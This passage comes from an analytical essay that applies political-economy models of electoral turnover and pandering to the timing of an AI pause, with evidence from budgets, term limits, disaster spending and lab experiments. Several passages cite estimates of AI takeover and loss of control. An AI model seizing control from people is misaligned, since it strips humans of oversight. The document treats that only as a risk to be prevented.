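Pandering leads to too little caution only if voters want too little. The condition v × (1 − 2q) > 1 also applies when voters fear something the incumbent knows is harmless. The incumbent then adopts an unnecessary precaution, because refusing would look careless and the truth might not emerge in time. Incumbents can also pander to interest groups rather than the general public. Maskin and Tirole (2019) consider an official with this motive, which pushes spending up. It could favor a precaution that comes with large contracts, but not one that mainly restricts a powerful industry.

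Surveys give some reason to doubt that voters undervalue prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong support in the United States for disaster prevention policies and candidates who pursue them, even among the least supportive groups. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), majorities held these preferences regardless of party or trust in government. If voters want more prevention than they get, an incumbent who followed public opinion would provide more of it, which counts against pandering as the reason for neglect. It doesn't count against the models of Fox and Van Weelden or Gailmard and Patty, in which voters would also be better off with more prevention but still give politicians no reason to supply it.

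## What the models predict for an AI pause

The models in the preceding sections were designed for budgets, public works and economic reforms. An AI pause differs from these in several ways, some of which reverse the usual prediction. The worked examples below combine parts of these models and use invented numbers. They show the direction and rough size of an effect but do not forecast what any government will do.

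### Shared harm and unshared cost

In Furusawa and Lai's waiting game, a party out of office gives the same reduced weight, w, to a project's costs and its benefits. That is reasonable for a bridge, which makes the party in office look good, but much less so for protection against losing control of AI. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that after such a loss of control, AI systems would run the world, and Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Politicians in and out of office would suffer alike, so w for this harm is close to 1. It may be lower for lesser harms, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, which would embarrass the government and might help the opposition.

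Slower growth from a pause hurts everyone, but the political damage falls mostly on the party that imposes it, which loses votes and donors. For this political damage, w may be close to zero, or even negative if the opposition gains from the government's unpopularity.

### How much danger an incumbent will accept

Suppose a pause has a political cost c in the term when it begins, and that it will begin either this term or, for certain, next term. Waiting adds a chance h of a loss L, which every party feels equally in or out of office. Paying the cost next term is worth bdc today, where b = p + (1 − p)w as before. The incumbent therefore delays if

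c(1 − bd) > hL.

The left side is what the incumbent saves by postponing the cost until next term, and the right side is the danger it accepts in return. Only the danger that a pause this term would remove counts towards h, so h is small if another country would build the same system anyway, however dangerous that system is.

If the loss is 20 times the political cost, d is 0.85 and w is 0, an incumbent sure of re-election delays when h is below 0.75 percent. This threshold comes entirely from ordinary discounting, which makes the political cost count for 15 percent less if it comes a term later. The threshold rises to 2.9 percent for an incumbent with even odds of re-election and to 5 percent for one sure to leave. At an h of 2 percent, then, a secure government acts but one in a close race delays. If the opposition would gain from the government's unpopularity, with w at −0.5, the thresholds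 for even odds and certain departure rise to 3.9 and 7.1 percent.

An L of 20 times c is low for a loss that might include human extinction. If L is 1,000 times c, the three thresholds for w = 0 fall to 0.015, 0.058 and 0.1 percent, but their ratios stay the same. Unless w is negative, the prospect of losing office can raise the threshold to at most 1/(1 − d) times its ordinary level, or 6.7 times in this example. Informed people's estimates of the danger in the next few years differ by a much larger factor.

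### When the next government may wait too

The example assumed that the next government would certainly act. But that government will face the same choice and may also prefer to wait. Suppose two identical parties have even odds in every election, and each term without a pause adds the same danger h. The outcome then has the same pattern as in Furusawa and Lai's game. If h is above 2.9 percent, the first government acts. If it is below 0.75 percent, no government ever does. In between, one party may leave the pause to the other, or each may act with probability

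2 × [1 − (1 − hL/c)/d].

(The formula ignores the possibility that the catastrophe has already happened, which matters little while h is small.)

If h is 2 percent, a government acts with probability 0.59, and the average wait is less than one term. If h is 1 percent, the probability is 0.12 and the average wait is seven or eight terms. The total danger is about 7 percent when h is 1 percent and 1.4 percent when h is 2 percent, because governments tolerate the smaller danger per term for much longer.

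### Renewal

Unlike a flood barrier, which stands once it is built, a pause lasts only while each government keeps it in force, so its cost recurs. The recurring cost weakens the effect of turnover on the starting date. Suppose a pause costs c in each of five terms, or about 20 years. Starting a term late moves one term's cost from now to five terms from now, which is so distant that even a secure government discounts it heavily. The thresholds become 2.8 percent for an incumbent sure of re-election, 3.9 percent for one with even odds and 5 percent for one sure to leave. If the pause has no end date, starting a term late avoids one term's cost altogether, and every incumbent has the same threshold of 5 percent.

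A pause between rivals may also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster. The country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. This leaves the other country less time to discover the cheating and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, which is still shorter than a four-year term. The values that the countries place on winning and on safety are illustrative, so the exact months mean little. But if the pattern is right, a government that inherits a pause will face rising monitoring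 costs to maintain it.

A pause can also fail without a formal repeal. An earlier forum post, *We're not ready*, warned that campaigning for a pause too soon might produce a partial one, such as a ban on large training runs that still lets companies make progress by improving their algorithms and buying more chips.

### What waiting does to the cost

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives reasons to expect that restraining AI will become harder with time, unlike completing the project in Furusawa and Lai's game. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies; six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI; and five as almost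 impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

That last development would change the task abruptly. Companies may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips to train a leading model, but anyone with the finished model can run it on a few. Inspectors can concentrate on large data centers until the model exists, but would then have to watch small clusters too, because nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Better training methods have a similar effect because they reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from the factor of 3 mentioned earlier to a factor of 60. The highest estimate would compound to a factor of 13 million over a four-year term.

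The political cost could rise or fall. Barnett expects investors and users to depend more on AI as it improves, but notes that job losses or misuse could turn the public against it. A government might sensibly wait if it expected voters to demand a pause soon. The table shows how large h must be before the incumbent acts, with L = 20c, d = 0.85 and w = 0 (except in the second row).

| Case | Sure of re-election | Even odds | Sure to leave |
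|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.75% | 2.9% | 5% |
| Opposition feels half the cost (w = 0.5) | 0.75% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Cost doubles by next term | Acts at any h | 0.75% | 5% |
| Cost halves by next term | 2.9% | 3.9% | 5% |
| Pause costs c in each of five terms | 2.8% | 3.9% | 5% |

If delaying a pause makes the consequences worse, a secure government acts at once because it expects to face them itself. This prospect doesn't influence an incumbent that is sure to leave and doesn't care what its successor faces. Evidence that delay is harmful should therefore persuade governments with good election prospects more than those about to lose.

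### Acting early against an incautious successor

The cases so far assume that both parties want the pause but each prefers that the other bear its cost. If one party would never impose a pause, the other can't leave the job to it. If the danger is the same in every term, the cautious party's threshold then falls to 0.75 percent whatever its chance of re-election, so turnover no longer causes delay. For some costs, the stronger party in Furusawa and Lai's game also acts because it can't leave the job to the other.

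If the danger is growing, fear of defeat can make a cautious government act sooner than a secure one would. Suppose there is no danger this term but a 10 percent chance of the loss afterwards unless a pause is in force, which makes the expected loss from the later danger 2c. A cautious government sure of re-election waits a term, which saves it 15 percent of the cost. If its chance of re-election is 50 percent, waiting gives it a half chance of bearing c next term and a half chance of suffering the danger under its rival. The expected loss from waiting is 0.85 × (0.5 × c + 0.5 × 2c) = 1.275c, more than the cost c of acting now. In this example, a cautious government acts at once if its chance of re-election is below 82 percent.

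The reversal occurs only if the later danger outweighs the cost of the pause and a hostile successor is unlikely to repeal the pause. At even odds, the cautious government acts immediately only if it thinks the chance that such a successor would repeal the pause is below about one third. If repeal is certain, acting early protects only the current term, and the threshold returns to 2.9 percent.

A government that expects its pause to be short-lived can still try to make a later one easier. Barnett recommends measures that stop well short of a pause, including tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places, developing ways to monitor data centers, requiring companies to report dangerous abilities, and sharing information between the United States and China. Suppose such preparation would decide whether the next government pauses. In the example with a later danger worth 2c, an incumbent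 with even odds of staying in office would value it at 0.85 × (2c − 0.5c), or about 1.3c. An incumbent sure to leave would value it at 1.7c, because it would share the safety but bear none of the later political cost. A departing government may therefore be the most willing to prepare a pause for its successor, even if it is the least willing to impose one itself.

### Danger within a single term

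All these calculations depend on how much of the danger falls before the next election. Christiano opened his first Toronto lecture by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year figure, which assumes AI companies take no proactive steps. More than two of those three years fall before the next US presidential inauguration, in January 2029.

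If a pause removed only a fifth of a 50 percent danger, h would be 10 percent, twice the highest threshold in the table. A government that believed this would pause even if it was certain to lose the next election. Turnover affects the decision most when a government is only partly convinced of the danger. Suppose it gives Christiano's figure a one-in-ten chance of being right, expects no danger otherwise, and thinks a pause would remove half the danger. Then h is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent. In the basic example, a secure government would pause at that level, but one with even odds of re-election would wait.

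Christiano directs his own appeal at the companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying of their work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." He argues for stopping now because, if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, thieves might steal the system or the methods behind it. Häggström (2026) explains in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that such a theft would make it harder to slow down, even after developers had found their systems uncontrollable.

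Gan's model of pacing gives another reason why a late pause may be worthless. In his 18-month scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A one-month pause at the start lowers it by about 3 percentage points, or by 6 if the company moves its research computers to safety work. Pausing later helps less, and after about month 16 it increases the danger, because the existing AI model is already dangerous and little of the remaining risk is avoidable. A government that left the decision to its successor could miss the whole period in which a pause would help.

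In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start, with research computers moved to safety work, cuts the danger from 75 percent to 15 percent. He notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. If the pause reduced a 5 percent danger by the same proportion, it would remove 4 percentage points. That would still be above the 2.9 percent threshold, but only if the dangerous period falls within the current term.

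Experts disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that human-level AI was about three decades away. In Asterisk's 2025 debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, one side argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A government that takes the 30-year view will put h for its own term close to zero, so it will postpone the pause whether or not it risks losing an election.

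### The case for waiting on the merits

Some opponents of an immediate pause expect powerful AI soon and still think delay would do more harm than good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could stop aging and extend that to 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch it now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

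The choice of when to launch is less one-sided. With a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, about 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at launch is P, and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if 0.1 × P is greater than 0.025 × (1 − P), which means P is above about 20 percent. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many cases he would speed up development and pause briefly once the system was ready, because researchers could then study the actual system. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do net harm.

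These results from Bostrom count only people who are already alive. Future generations would have reason to prefer a much longer wait if it made their existence more likely. In his reply, *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls support for accelerating AI abhorrent under present circumstances. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers humanity's long-run survival and still finds that delay can backfire. Superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so postponing it lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is large compared with the others. Chips that pile up during a pause could also cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards.

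A government that accepted Bostrom's argument would reject a pause today and favor one later. A government with a present bias from electoral turnover would say the same. But the first should be ready to pause when AI reaches a certain level of ability, even just before an election, while the second will find a reason to postpone the pause again.

### Predictions to compare with the record

1. If turnover causes the delay, governments should favor pauses that begin soon after the next election and be willing to write the date into law. If they think that a pause is a mistake, they should resist binding their successors. If they are waiting for better timing, they should tie the pause to what AI can do.

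2. When both parties accept the need for a pause, incumbents who are likely to lose should delay more than secure ones. When the rival party opposes a pause, a cautious incumbent facing defeat should hurry, and should choose measures that are hard to repeal.

3. Election prospects should make the most difference to governments that see a moderate danger in their own term. Those that dismiss the danger should wait, and those that think it is large should act, whatever the polls say about their chances.

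4. A government that publicly accepts a large danger before the next election and still does nothing is evidence against turnover as the cause. It may doubt that a pause would work, or fear that another country would continue.

5. Governments should adopt cheap preparations, such as tracking chips, well before they accept a pause. Widespread neglect of these would suggest disbelief, lobbying or a lack of interest from voters.

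6. Election prospects should affect the timing of a short pause with a fixed length more than that of an open-ended one.

7. If pandering causes the delay, policy should change when public opinion does, even without new evidence about the danger, and leaders who cannot run again should be more willing to act. Under the turnover models, leaders in a final term should be less willing to pay for a pause themselves, unless they expect their successors to refuse.

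## Evidence from budgets, term limits and elections after disasters

Economists have tested the turnover and signaling models mostly on debt, because governments decide how much to borrow every year and publish the result. An incumbent's expected chance of defeat is harder to measure because governments don't publish it. Cause and effect can also run both ways, since a government that expects a close race may borrow to improve its odds. Pettersson-Lidbom knew of four earlier studies, none of which found systematic evidence of strategic borrowing. He thought this was partly because of the data, since the US federal government has held too few elections for a statistical test and rich countries differ so much in their institutions that comparing them can mislead.

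### Debt in Swedish municipalities

Pettersson Lidbom instead studied 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994. They all held elections at the same time every three years, worked under the same rules, had a legal right to borrow, and had parties that were clearly on the left or the right. He first measured expected defeat by whether each government lost the next election. Some results are surprises, so this measure contains errors that make any effect look smaller than it is. He therefore also estimated each government's risk of defeat from how often power changed hands in its municipality over the whole period. Power never changed hands in 117 municipalities, where incumbents averaged 62 percent of the vote, and changed at least three times in 90 others, where they averaged less than 54 percent.

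The table gives his estimates after controlling for inherited debt, income, population and the numbers of young and old people. Each figure shows how much debt differed from that under a right-wing government certain to stay in office, in 1991 kronor per resident (about six to the dollar). Average debt was 11,209 kronor.

| Government | Debt if certain to stay | Debt if certain to lose | Effect of expecting defeat |
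|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing | 0 | +1,654 | 15 percent of average debt more |
| Left-wing | +1,097 | −182 | 11 percent of average debt less |

Persson and Svensson's model predicts this pattern. Under Alesina and Tabellini's model, both sides would have borrowed more. Swedish parties also disagreed about spending, as Persson and Svensson assume. In a companion study, Pettersson Lidbom found that a change from left-wing to right-wing government cut spending by 1.6 percent immediately and by about 12 percent in the long run.

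Few governments are certain of either victory or defeat. If the chance of defeat rises from 10 to 50 percent, the same estimates imply that debt would be about 6 percent higher under a right-wing government and 5 percent lower under a left-wing one.

The study's main weakness is that it estimates the risk of defeat from each municipality's history, and places with close elections might borrow differently for other reasons. A statistical check found no sign of such lasting differences, and a companion study that followed the same municipalities over time gave similar results. In election years, right-wing governments that went on to lose raised debt by about 12 percent, compared with 6 percent for those that went on to win. Left-wing governments raised it by 1.5 percent when they went on to lose and 7.2 percent when they went on to win. The borrowing by eventual winners on both sides looks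 more like spending to impress voters than a strategy against a rival.

Municipalities where power often changed hands did not build up debt faster than others, because expected defeat led right-wing governments to leave more debt and left-wing governments to leave less. To leave less debt, a left-wing government facing defeat had to tax more or spend less in its own last term. This supports the prediction that a government will sometimes accept a burden early because of who it expects to succeed it. A cautious government that expected an incautious successor would be in a similar position on AI.

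### Deficits in 79 countries

Seiferling (2019), in *Fiscal deficits and executive planning horizons*, tested whether national governments in 79 countries ran larger deficits between 1980 and 2012 when they were more likely to lose office. He used each government's lead over the opposition and the size of past vote swings to estimate its chance of losing. According to his summary, a government certain to lose ran a deficit 0.64 to 1.05 percent of GDP larger than one certain to stay.

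The two main estimates for the full sample are 0.75 and 0.86 percent. The estimate from a smaller sample of 21 countries with more detailed voting data is 0.64 percent, but its margin of error includes zero. The measure of risk for the full sample is also rough. Its correlation with the more detailed measure is only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

A steady rise in deficits with the risk of defeat fits the turnover models. But a government that borrows to win votes should borrow most in a close race, so Seiferling also tested for a curve. With one of his two measures of the opposition's strength, deficits peaked when the chance of losing was about 48 percent, and a government certain to lose ran about the same deficit as one certain to stay. With the other measure, he could not distinguish the curve from a straight line. Seiferling considers the straight line more robust, but the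 data do not show whether governments borrow because they expect to lose or to improve their chances of winning.

The national figures do match the Swedish ones on ideology. Right-wing governments ran deficits 0.73 percent of GDP smaller than centrist ones did, but nearly all of that difference disappeared when the main opposition party was on the left. Countries with a balanced-budget rule had deficits about 0.75 percent of GDP smaller than countries without one. The rule seems to have lowered deficits in general, but it did not measurably weaken the link between expected defeat and borrowing.

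Seiferling cites two studies that used less direct measures and found similar results. Edwards and Tabellini found some evidence that developing countries with more frequent changes of government ran larger deficits, and Debrun and Kumar found weaker budgets under unstable governments in the European Union. But economic trouble causes deficits and may also cause frequent changes of government.

All these studies measure how much governments borrow. None compares a government's earlier budget plans with what it did when the planned year arrived, so none can detect a preference reversal. They are evidence that expected defeat can change how a government treats the future, but they cannot distinguish present bias from plain impatience.

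### Leaders who cannot run again

Term limits provide a cleaner test, because a leader barred from the next election can't borrow to win it and knows years in advance when the job will end. Timothy Besley and Anne Case published the best-known study in 1995, on US governors from 1950 to 1986. According to Seiferling's summary, states whose governors could not run again had sales taxes $7 to $8 higher per person, income taxes $9 higher and spending $15 higher.

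In these figures, governors who no longer needed votes let taxes rise by roughly enough to cover their extra spending. If the end of a career had made them careless about the future, they might have borrowed instead and left the debt to their successors, although many states restrict deficits and may have given them little choice. The result fits the electoral models better, since governors who still needed votes held down the taxes that voters could see. The totals don't show what the money bought, so the higher taxes aren't evidence that governors who no longer needed votes were more farsighted.

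Environmental policy shows the influence of voters more clearly. John List and Daniel Sturm (2006) compared state environmental spending under US governors who could run again and governors who could not. Those who could run again spent more than term-limited governors in states where many people belonged to environmental groups, and less in states where few did. The prospect of an election pushed policy toward local opinion, as models of pandering predict. By the same logic, a president in a final term would be freer to defy voters on an AI pause, whether by imposing one they opposed or refusing one they wanted.

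Besley and Case found weaker effects when they returned to the subject in 2003 with more recent data. James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) offered a reason. Governors barred from running have often already won re-election once, so they tend to be more experienced, and probably more able, than governors in a first term. Because some states allowed only one term and others two, the three researchers could compare governors with the same experience. States whose governors could run again had faster economic growth, lower taxes and spending, and lower borrowing costs.

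That last finding counts against the idea that removing elections lengthens horizons, because lenders care about what a state will be able to pay years later. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) found a similar benefit from elections in audits of Brazilian municipalities, where mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent less public money than those who could not. Both results fit Bonfiglioli and Gancia's warning that a term limit removes the reward for effort along with the temptation to neglect investment.

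Seiferling reports a study by Alt and Rose of 45 US states between 1974 and 1999. States whose governors had approval ratings between 40 and 60 percent, which suggests a close race, spent $38 more per person in election years than in the middle of the term. In the signaling models, an election matters most to an incumbent when the result is in doubt. A turnover model with a fixed chance of defeat does not explain why spending would rise just before the vote.

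None of these studies supports a simple forecast of how leaders behave in their final years. A departing governor may hand over to an ally, and a party that hopes to keep the office can still discipline its outgoing leader. The turnover models predict carelessness only if the leader stops caring about both the party and the public.

### Governments that imposed costs early

All democracies hold frequent elections, but some take much more care of the future than others. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing* (Jacobs 2004) gives several examples. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, Belgium's public debt rose from 50 to 120 percent of national income, while Britain's fell from about 75 percent to below 30. In the late 1990s, South Korea harvested less than a tenth of its annual forest growth, while Belgium and Finland harvested almost three quarters of theirs. In the 1970s, Denmark and Finland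 were cutting trees faster than their forests grew, but they later stopped. Economic conditions explain part of these differences, but Jacobs attributes much of the variation to political choices.

He uses the term "policy investment" for a choice in which a government imposes costs soon, builds up resources and dedicates them to a distant purpose. His example of how strange this can look is the US Social Security program of 1935. Its old-age insurance did nothing for people who were already old in the Depression, because it would pay its first benefits years later, and only to people who had contributed while working. President Roosevelt signed the law a year before he faced re-election, and the payroll taxes began in January 1937, two months after he won. This timing fits the prediction that an incumbent will favor a cost that starts just after the next election and will be willing to write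 the date into law, although a new tax system also takes time to set up.

In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Jacobs compared a century of pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He found that governments invested only when they had some protection from electoral punishment, confidence that the investment would pay off, and institutions that kept organized groups from shifting the cost to others. Canada met these conditions in 1997, when federal and provincial governments agreed to raise pension contributions from about 6 percent of covered earnings to 9.9 percent by 2003 and invest the surplus.

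Fuel taxes are a harder case, because drivers see the price every time they fill up, while the climate benefits are slow and go mostly to other countries. Jared Finnegan compared gasoline taxes in rich democracies from the late 1980s to 2013 and found that governments taxed gasoline more heavily when they faced weaker electoral competition. This is some of the most relevant evidence for a pause, because the tax is visible and its benefits are distant. It doesn't favor either family of models, since a government that is far ahead expects to be in office when the benefits arrive and can also lose some votes without losing power. Countries with safer governments may also differ in other ways, such as how much their citizens rely on cars.

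Jacobs argues in the 2004 paper that uncertainty distinguishes long-term policy from ordinary disputes over who gets what. When nobody knows how large the benefits will be or who will receive them, politicians' beliefs about the future can matter more than what they stand to gain. A pause is an extreme case because its benefits depend on how dangerous AI is and on whether researchers use the time well, whereas Canada's governments could project contributions, retirements and investment returns over decades.

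### Relief, preparedness and votes

Researchers can use spending on natural disasters to compare what prevention achieves with what voters reward. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined US county records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes within each county, so that permanent differences between counties would not affect the results, and controlled for national conditions in each election year.

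An increase in disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election added about 0.8 percentage points to the vote for the president's party in that county, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Only direct payments to individuals had this effect. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, and the margin of error rules out a gain of much more than 0.1 points for the same increase.

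Federal spending changed as these rewards would suggest. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Over the same period, spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding a firefighting grant program that grew sharply after the September 11 attacks. This does not prove that politicians were responding to electoral rewards, because a series of large disasters around 1990 had also exposed failures in helping victims, which could explain the increase in relief.

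#### The return on a dollar of preparedness

Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. They found that a 1 percent increase in preparedness over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105 percent. The increase would have cost $6.7 million and saved about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. They reached the $15 estimate by adding the savings in later terms, assuming a 4 percent annual interest rate and that the investments lose 6 percent of their effectiveness each year.

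The $15 is an average, and the next project might do less good if officials had already chosen the best ones. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27, and whether turnover can explain the neglect depends on where in that range the return falls. For a government that has even odds of re-election and cares nothing for public benefits in opposition, b is 0.5. If d is 0.85 and $1 brings later benefits worth $15, spending it now is worth 0.5 × 15 − 1 = $6.50 to the government, while leaving the project to the next term is worth 0.5 × 0.85 × (15 − 1) = $5.95. The government acts at once, so fear of defeat would not explain the neglect. If the benefits are worth only $3, acting now is worth $0.50 and waiting is worth $0.85, so the government waits. Acting now becomes the better choice at a return of about $7.70.

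#### Do voters dislike prevention?

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because voters do not reward spending before a disaster has happened. But the voters in their data were not especially forgetful, since spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. The largest projects did not win votes. Voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved the credit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

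Studies in other countries have also found that voters favor relief, though they sometimes reward prevention too. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) reviews this research and describes a study of droughts in Brazil in which voters rewarded the president's party for both kinds of spending. The effects of relief were larger and held up better under different statistical methods. A Colombian study found that mayors gained votes from private payments after a disaster but did not gain significantly from local public goods. Hartmann cautions that such correlations do not show what voters would prefer if they knew how well each policy worked, and his own survey experiment in Malawi suggests that voters doubt preparedness will work.

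*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, by Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short, is the most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra's conclusion. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent said government should give priority to prevention and 20 percent said relief. Respondents also gave more support to imaginary governors who had raised taxes to pay for prevention. In a second survey in 2023, after the pandemic had receded, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, but respondents still put prevention ahead of relief.

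To check whether people mean what they tell survey researchers, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to preparing for natural disasters between 1990 and 2022. State legislatures had put 11 of these on general election ballots, and voters approved nine (82 percent). Over a similar period, voters approved 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on general election ballots. With only 11 cases, the difference amounts to about one measure. The votes do show that people will pay for prevention when asked directly, including for one program that cost $6 billion.

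These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if voters want prevention but rarely hear that an incumbent has provided it. An improved levee gets little attention compared with a flood and the relief checks that follow. Short told Georgia Tech in 2026 that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed. Politicians may not know this. Research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, described in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. An incumbent who believes this would neglect prevention in an effort to please voters, even though voters want it.

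Voters can also be less short-sighted than politicians expect. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen (2008) studied elections in 74 countries between 1960 and 2003 and found no group of countries in which larger deficits helped leaders win re-election. In rich countries and long-established democracies, larger deficits made defeat more likely. Seiferling nevertheless found that deficits were about 0.4 percent of GDP larger in election years. Some governments may be misjudging their voters, or spending on groups whose support they need even though the electorate as a whole disapproves of the deficit.

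### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Floods are frequent enough for people to learn from them. In 95 percent of Healy and Malhotra's observations, the county had suffered at least one event that caused $50,000 or more in damage during the previous three years. Researchers could therefore estimate what preparedness saved, and voters had regular reminders of the danger. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can make a similar estimate for one. If incumbents gain little from preventing floods, they have even less reason to expect votes for preventing a danger unfamiliar to voters.

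However, a pause would be far more conspicuous than a flood-control grant. Preparedness wins no votes, perhaps partly because hardly anybody notices a program costing a dollar or two per person. Healy and Malhotra note that the US government spent heavily on airport security after September 11, when the danger was vivid and travelers could see the precautions. But attention can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. A frightening AI incident might likewise make a pause popular for a short time, and a government that waited for the next term could miss the opportunity.

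Voters would also notice the costs of a pause, which would make it harder to enact. A pause would slow growth and might hurt the stock market, whereas disaster preparedness cost so little that voters had almost nothing to punish. Fuel taxes are a better guide to how voters and governments respond to such visible costs.

The evidence on relief applies best to AI accidents that a country can recover from. After a cyberattack on hospitals, a government could win credit for compensating the victims, as it does after a flood, and this weakens its incentive to prevent the attack. A government could not send relief after permanently losing control of AI, so an incumbent who took that danger seriously could not expect to gain votes by responding afterward.

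Debt is a more distant comparison. A government can respond to a greater risk of defeat by borrowing slightly more, and the effects in Sweden and in Seiferling's 79 countries are similarly small. Imposing a pause is closer to a yes-or-no decision, so an influence of that size would change the outcome only for a government that was already almost undecided.

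## Laboratory and survey experiments on delay

In a laboratory, researchers can set participants' chance of losing power, keep other conditions the same and pay participants according to their decisions. But they usually have to work with students and small sums of money.

### Committees that may lose control of the budget

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Political Economy of Public Debt*, studied 185 students at Caltech and Columbia, who earned $24 each on average. The students sat on committees of five that received 150 units of money in each of two periods. In the first period, a committee could borrow up to all of the second period's money, or save for that period, at no interest. It could spend on a shared project that benefited all five members or on payments to particular members. Each member proposed a budget, a computer picked one at random, and the committee voted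 on it.

The members who pass a budget tend to pay themselves, and they may not be in the winning group next time. If three votes are enough and each winning group forms at random, a member of the current group has a 60 percent chance of being in the next one. This chance corresponds to p in the turnover models, and the researchers varied it by changing the number of votes needed to pass a budget.

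| Votes needed | Chance of being in the next winning group | Predicted debt | Average debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 140.2 | 98.8 |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 121.3 | 12.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 80.6 | −2.9 (a small saving) |

Less secure groups borrowed more, as the theory predicts, but all groups borrowed less than predicted. Many students balanced the budget. Under the three-vote rule, 68 percent of proposals did so, although nothing in the game required it. Practice brought the two-vote committees closer to the prediction, as their average debt rose from 54 in the first five rounds to 114 in later ones. It made little difference to the three-vote committees in the table.

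The voting rule is an imperfect stand-in for political security, because someone who needs four votes must also satisfy more people, which favors the shared project whether or not anyone fears losing control. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey's published version (2020) includes a cleaner test that lets the first period's majority also commit the committee to a policy for the second. The bias against the second period then disappeared under every voting rule. Shortsighted students would have kept overspending in the first period, so this suggests that the fear of losing control caused the bias.

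The researchers also varied the chance that a crisis in the second period would make the shared project five times as valuable. Under the three-vote rule, committees borrowed 57.9 on average when the chance was 1 in 12 and only 12.5 when it was 1 in 2. The difference of 45 is larger than the 27 that the theory predicts. Everyone gained from the project in a crisis, whoever controlled the budget, so the crisis is the experiment's closest parallel to a danger that parties share in and out of office. The result supports the earlier argument that the prospect of defeat should matter less for a shared catastrophe than for money that the winners divide. But the students knew the exact odds of a crisis, and no government knows those odds for AI.

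The four-vote rule protected the second period best, but committees rejected 44 percent of the proposals they voted on, compared with 25 percent under the three-vote rule. In the laboratory, a rejection only delayed the decision, but a legislature that needed a large majority to impose an AI pause might keep arguing while the danger grew.

People borrow more freely when someone else will have to repay all of the debt. In *Understanding the Emergence of Public Debt*, Fochmann, Sadrieh and Weimann (2014) let groups vote on paying for public goods with debt that later taxes had to repay. Groups with a single generation of voters borrowed prudently, but when there were several generations, debt rose quickly as soon as voters could pass the burden to later ones. Debt ceilings did not solve the problem. Voters who would not be there for the repayment are more like a leader who never returns to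 office than a party that can expect to govern again.

### Present bias without elections

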